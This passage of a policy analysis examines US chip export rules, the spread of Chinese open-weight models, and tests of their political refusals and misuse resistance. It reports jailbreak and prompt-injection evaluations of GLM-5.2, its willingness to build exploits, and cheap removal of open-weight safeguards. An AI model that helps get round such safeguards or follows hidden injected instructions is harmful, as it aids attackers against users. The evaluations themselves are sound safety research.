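A company that has downloaded a model can run it without the developer's help, either on its own servers or on capacity rented from any cloud provider. It can also adapt the model, rename it and build it into other products. If Alibaba lost all its Nvidia chips tomorrow, Airbnb's assistant, which uses an Alibaba model, would still answer guests as before.

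Airbnb's use of Qwen also depends entirely on compute in the United States. The November rule limits the chips that Chinese developers can use abroad, but it does not stop American companies from running Chinese models on American chips. Users supply most of the compute that runs an open-weight model and thereby spreads its values.

A developer with too few chips has a good reason to publish its weights, because it can then reach users around the world without having to serve them itself. The News reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, thinks this openness helps Chinese companies innovate close to the frontier despite their limited compute.

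The strategy may not last. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Existing copies would remain in use either way.

#### How quickly influence fades

Published models eventually lose users when better ones appear. Meta's Llama is the clearest example. Developers based 44% of new adaptations on Llama models in August 2024, but only 11% in February 2026. Meta's share of use on OpenRouter fell faster, from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, according to Lambert and Brand, whose data cover only the ten most popular open models each month.

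Meta had plenty of chips during this period, so a lack of compute did not cause Llama's decline. But the decline gives a rough idea of how long a developer that fell behind for lack of compute could remain influential. Programmers who can switch models by changing a line of code might leave within a year, while adapted versions of the developer's models built into other products would stay in use longer.

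Falling behind may also take longer than one would expect from the frontier figures, because about three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on that many tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. A Chinese developer can still rent 760 H100s in one data centre without a licence, and these could complete the training in about ten weeks.

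A developer limited to that many chips could therefore keep producing the model sizes people download most. Its small models would probably fall behind other developers', because developers often use a large model to help train smaller ones. But the rule would take several generations of models to remove Chinese values from this part of the market.

### What Chinese law requires of a model's answers

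Which developers have the chips matters much more if Chinese and American developers train their models to behave differently, and Chinese law makes that likely on at least some subjects. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. They also ban some content that most countries would restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism.

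A technical standard from 2024 turned these principles into tests. Before launching a service, a provider is supposed to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The provider must also write at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers about politics, because a model that refused every political question would fail the second test.

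The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer could legally train a less restricted model for foreigners. However, training a second version costs money, and publishing the same one everywhere is easier. People who download the model also get any restrictions built into its weights, but not those the developer applies with a separate filter on its own website.

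### How Chinese and American models compare

#### Political answers

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community. Its most useful experiment kept a political request the same but set it in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused considerably more often when the request concerned China, a difference that general caution about politics alone would not explain.

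A second experiment varied whether the request criticised the government and whether it would help people organise. The Chinese models reacted more strongly to organising than to criticism, and often refused to help with peaceful pro-government rallies. This matches earlier research on Chinese internet censors, who tolerated much complaint but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets. The models were less selective than the censors and also refused some requests for criticism unrelated to organising.

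Liu and colleagues compared how often Chinese and American models refuse political requests and found that the size of the gap depended on which models they chose. They caution that Chinese and American developers differ in their data and methods as well as their laws, so the experiments cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and concluded that censorship in DeepSeek's models could pose risks to users. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

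The language of the question can matter as much as the developer. In a later evaluation, CAISI found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the party's talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese, roughly the same as one of DeepSeek's models, but only 7% of the time in English and hardly ever in Spanish or Arabic. Someone using the model in one of those other languages would therefore see much less of the party's influence than someone using it in Chinese.

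CAISI has an obvious interest in these comparisons. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts Chinese developers' access to chips, and the Trump administration's AI plan directed it to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. A test designed for that purpose can't show whether American models favour their own government's positions. CAISI also appears to have stopped publishing this work. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, complained about this in an August letter to the commerce secretary. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on political answers.

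#### Whether the politics survives adaptation

Companies usually adapt an open-weight model before using it, and political restrictions may not survive the changes. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model for financial work on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. It then gave both models 152 pairs of similar questions, with one in each pair about China and the other about something else, and had AI models from four American developers judge the answers. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. When asked about the detention of Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of camps, while CTGT's described them.

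This is one experiment with one pair of models, and CTGT sells distilled models, although it doesn't base those on Chinese ones. Airbnb customised Qwen itself rather than distilling it, so more of the original behaviour may remain there. But even an unaltered model has few occasions to comment on Chinese politics while helping someone change a booking, so the number of people who use Chinese models is a poor measure of how many receive political answers from them.

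#### Resistance to misuse

The clearest safety comparison is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both ways. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, without saying the purpose was criminal, it never refused.

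On sensitive questions about biology, GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones. It also seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document the model is working with. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

GLM-5.2's open weights, rather than its Chinese origin, probably explain part of the gap with American models. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers apply for public use, but it ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI servers, without any filters Z.AI might add to its own service. That setup was realistic, because an attacker could run GLM-5.2 the same way. But to separate the effect of open weights from that of nationality, CAISI would also need to test an American open-weight model such as Reflection's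 Beam.

An attacker can also remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee says this costs a few thousand dollars of compute for Z.AI's newest model. It adds that an American developer found the model about as good at building complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Z.AI built the model while on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, so restrictions on the company had not prevented this ability from becoming publicly available.

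CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. TechInformed points out that the evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards in the same evaluation to measure what those models could do, so their scores don't show whether the public versions would have refused.

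#### Differences within each country

The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, from two companies that put a lot of work into refusals. The tests did not include SpaceX's Grok, which produced the sexualised images that regulators investigated. Using Grok as the American example might have given quite different results, at least on some kinds of misuse.

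Chinese developers vary too. GLM-5.2 is stricter about biology than other Chinese models, and Kimi K2 Thinking answers political questions much more freely in English than in Chinese. A government that allocates compute by nationality therefore favours a group of developers who disagree with each other on most safety questions. The best-supported difference between the two groups concerns Chinese politics, and BIS did not cite that as its reason for the November rule.

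### Whether denial builds a separate supply chain

If Chinese developers can train good models on Chinese chips, American export rules lose most of their power over them. Critics of the rules have long warned that denying Chinese companies American chips would speed this up, and the three big companies' new budgets are consistent with that warning. If Tencent spent half of the 30 billion yuan it had planned for Nvidia chips on Chinese chips instead, Chinese suppliers would gain about $2.2 billion in one year. Two of Reuters' sources expect some of the money to go to Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs.

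Extra orders produce more chips only if factories can make them. Reuters' sources said Chinese production already falls short of demand, and SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, has faced limits on expanding. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. According to AsiaOne, Taiwan's TSMC has suspended some of the designers' advanced orders and is steering them towards much older processes.

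Earlier in 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP similarly found that China could not make advanced AI chips in the quantity or quality it needed, so its developers depended on foreign cloud services. The committee wants tighter controls, so it has reason to stress China's weakness, but Reuters' sources in the Chinese industry describe the same shortage.

For the next year or two, Chinese companies will probably have fewer chips rather than replace the ones they lose. Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, which would be unlikely if those providers could switch smoothly to domestic suppliers.

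The longer-term effect depends on what has limited Chinese chipmakers. If they mainly lack manufacturing equipment, more orders will raise their prices and profits without adding much output. If they have also lacked customers willing to adapt software to unfamiliar chips, the rule could help them a great deal, because developers now have to do that work. Once a developer has done it, the cost of leaving Nvidia (*s* in the bargaining model) is much lower, and would stay lower even if Washington relaxed the rule.

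That would also limit what the United States could ask for later. If BIS made outside testing a condition of licensing a data centre to serve Moonshot, the company might well agree to avoid a year's delay, but it would have little reason to if it could train on Huawei's chips instead. By early December BIS had not announced any licensing decisions under the new rule.
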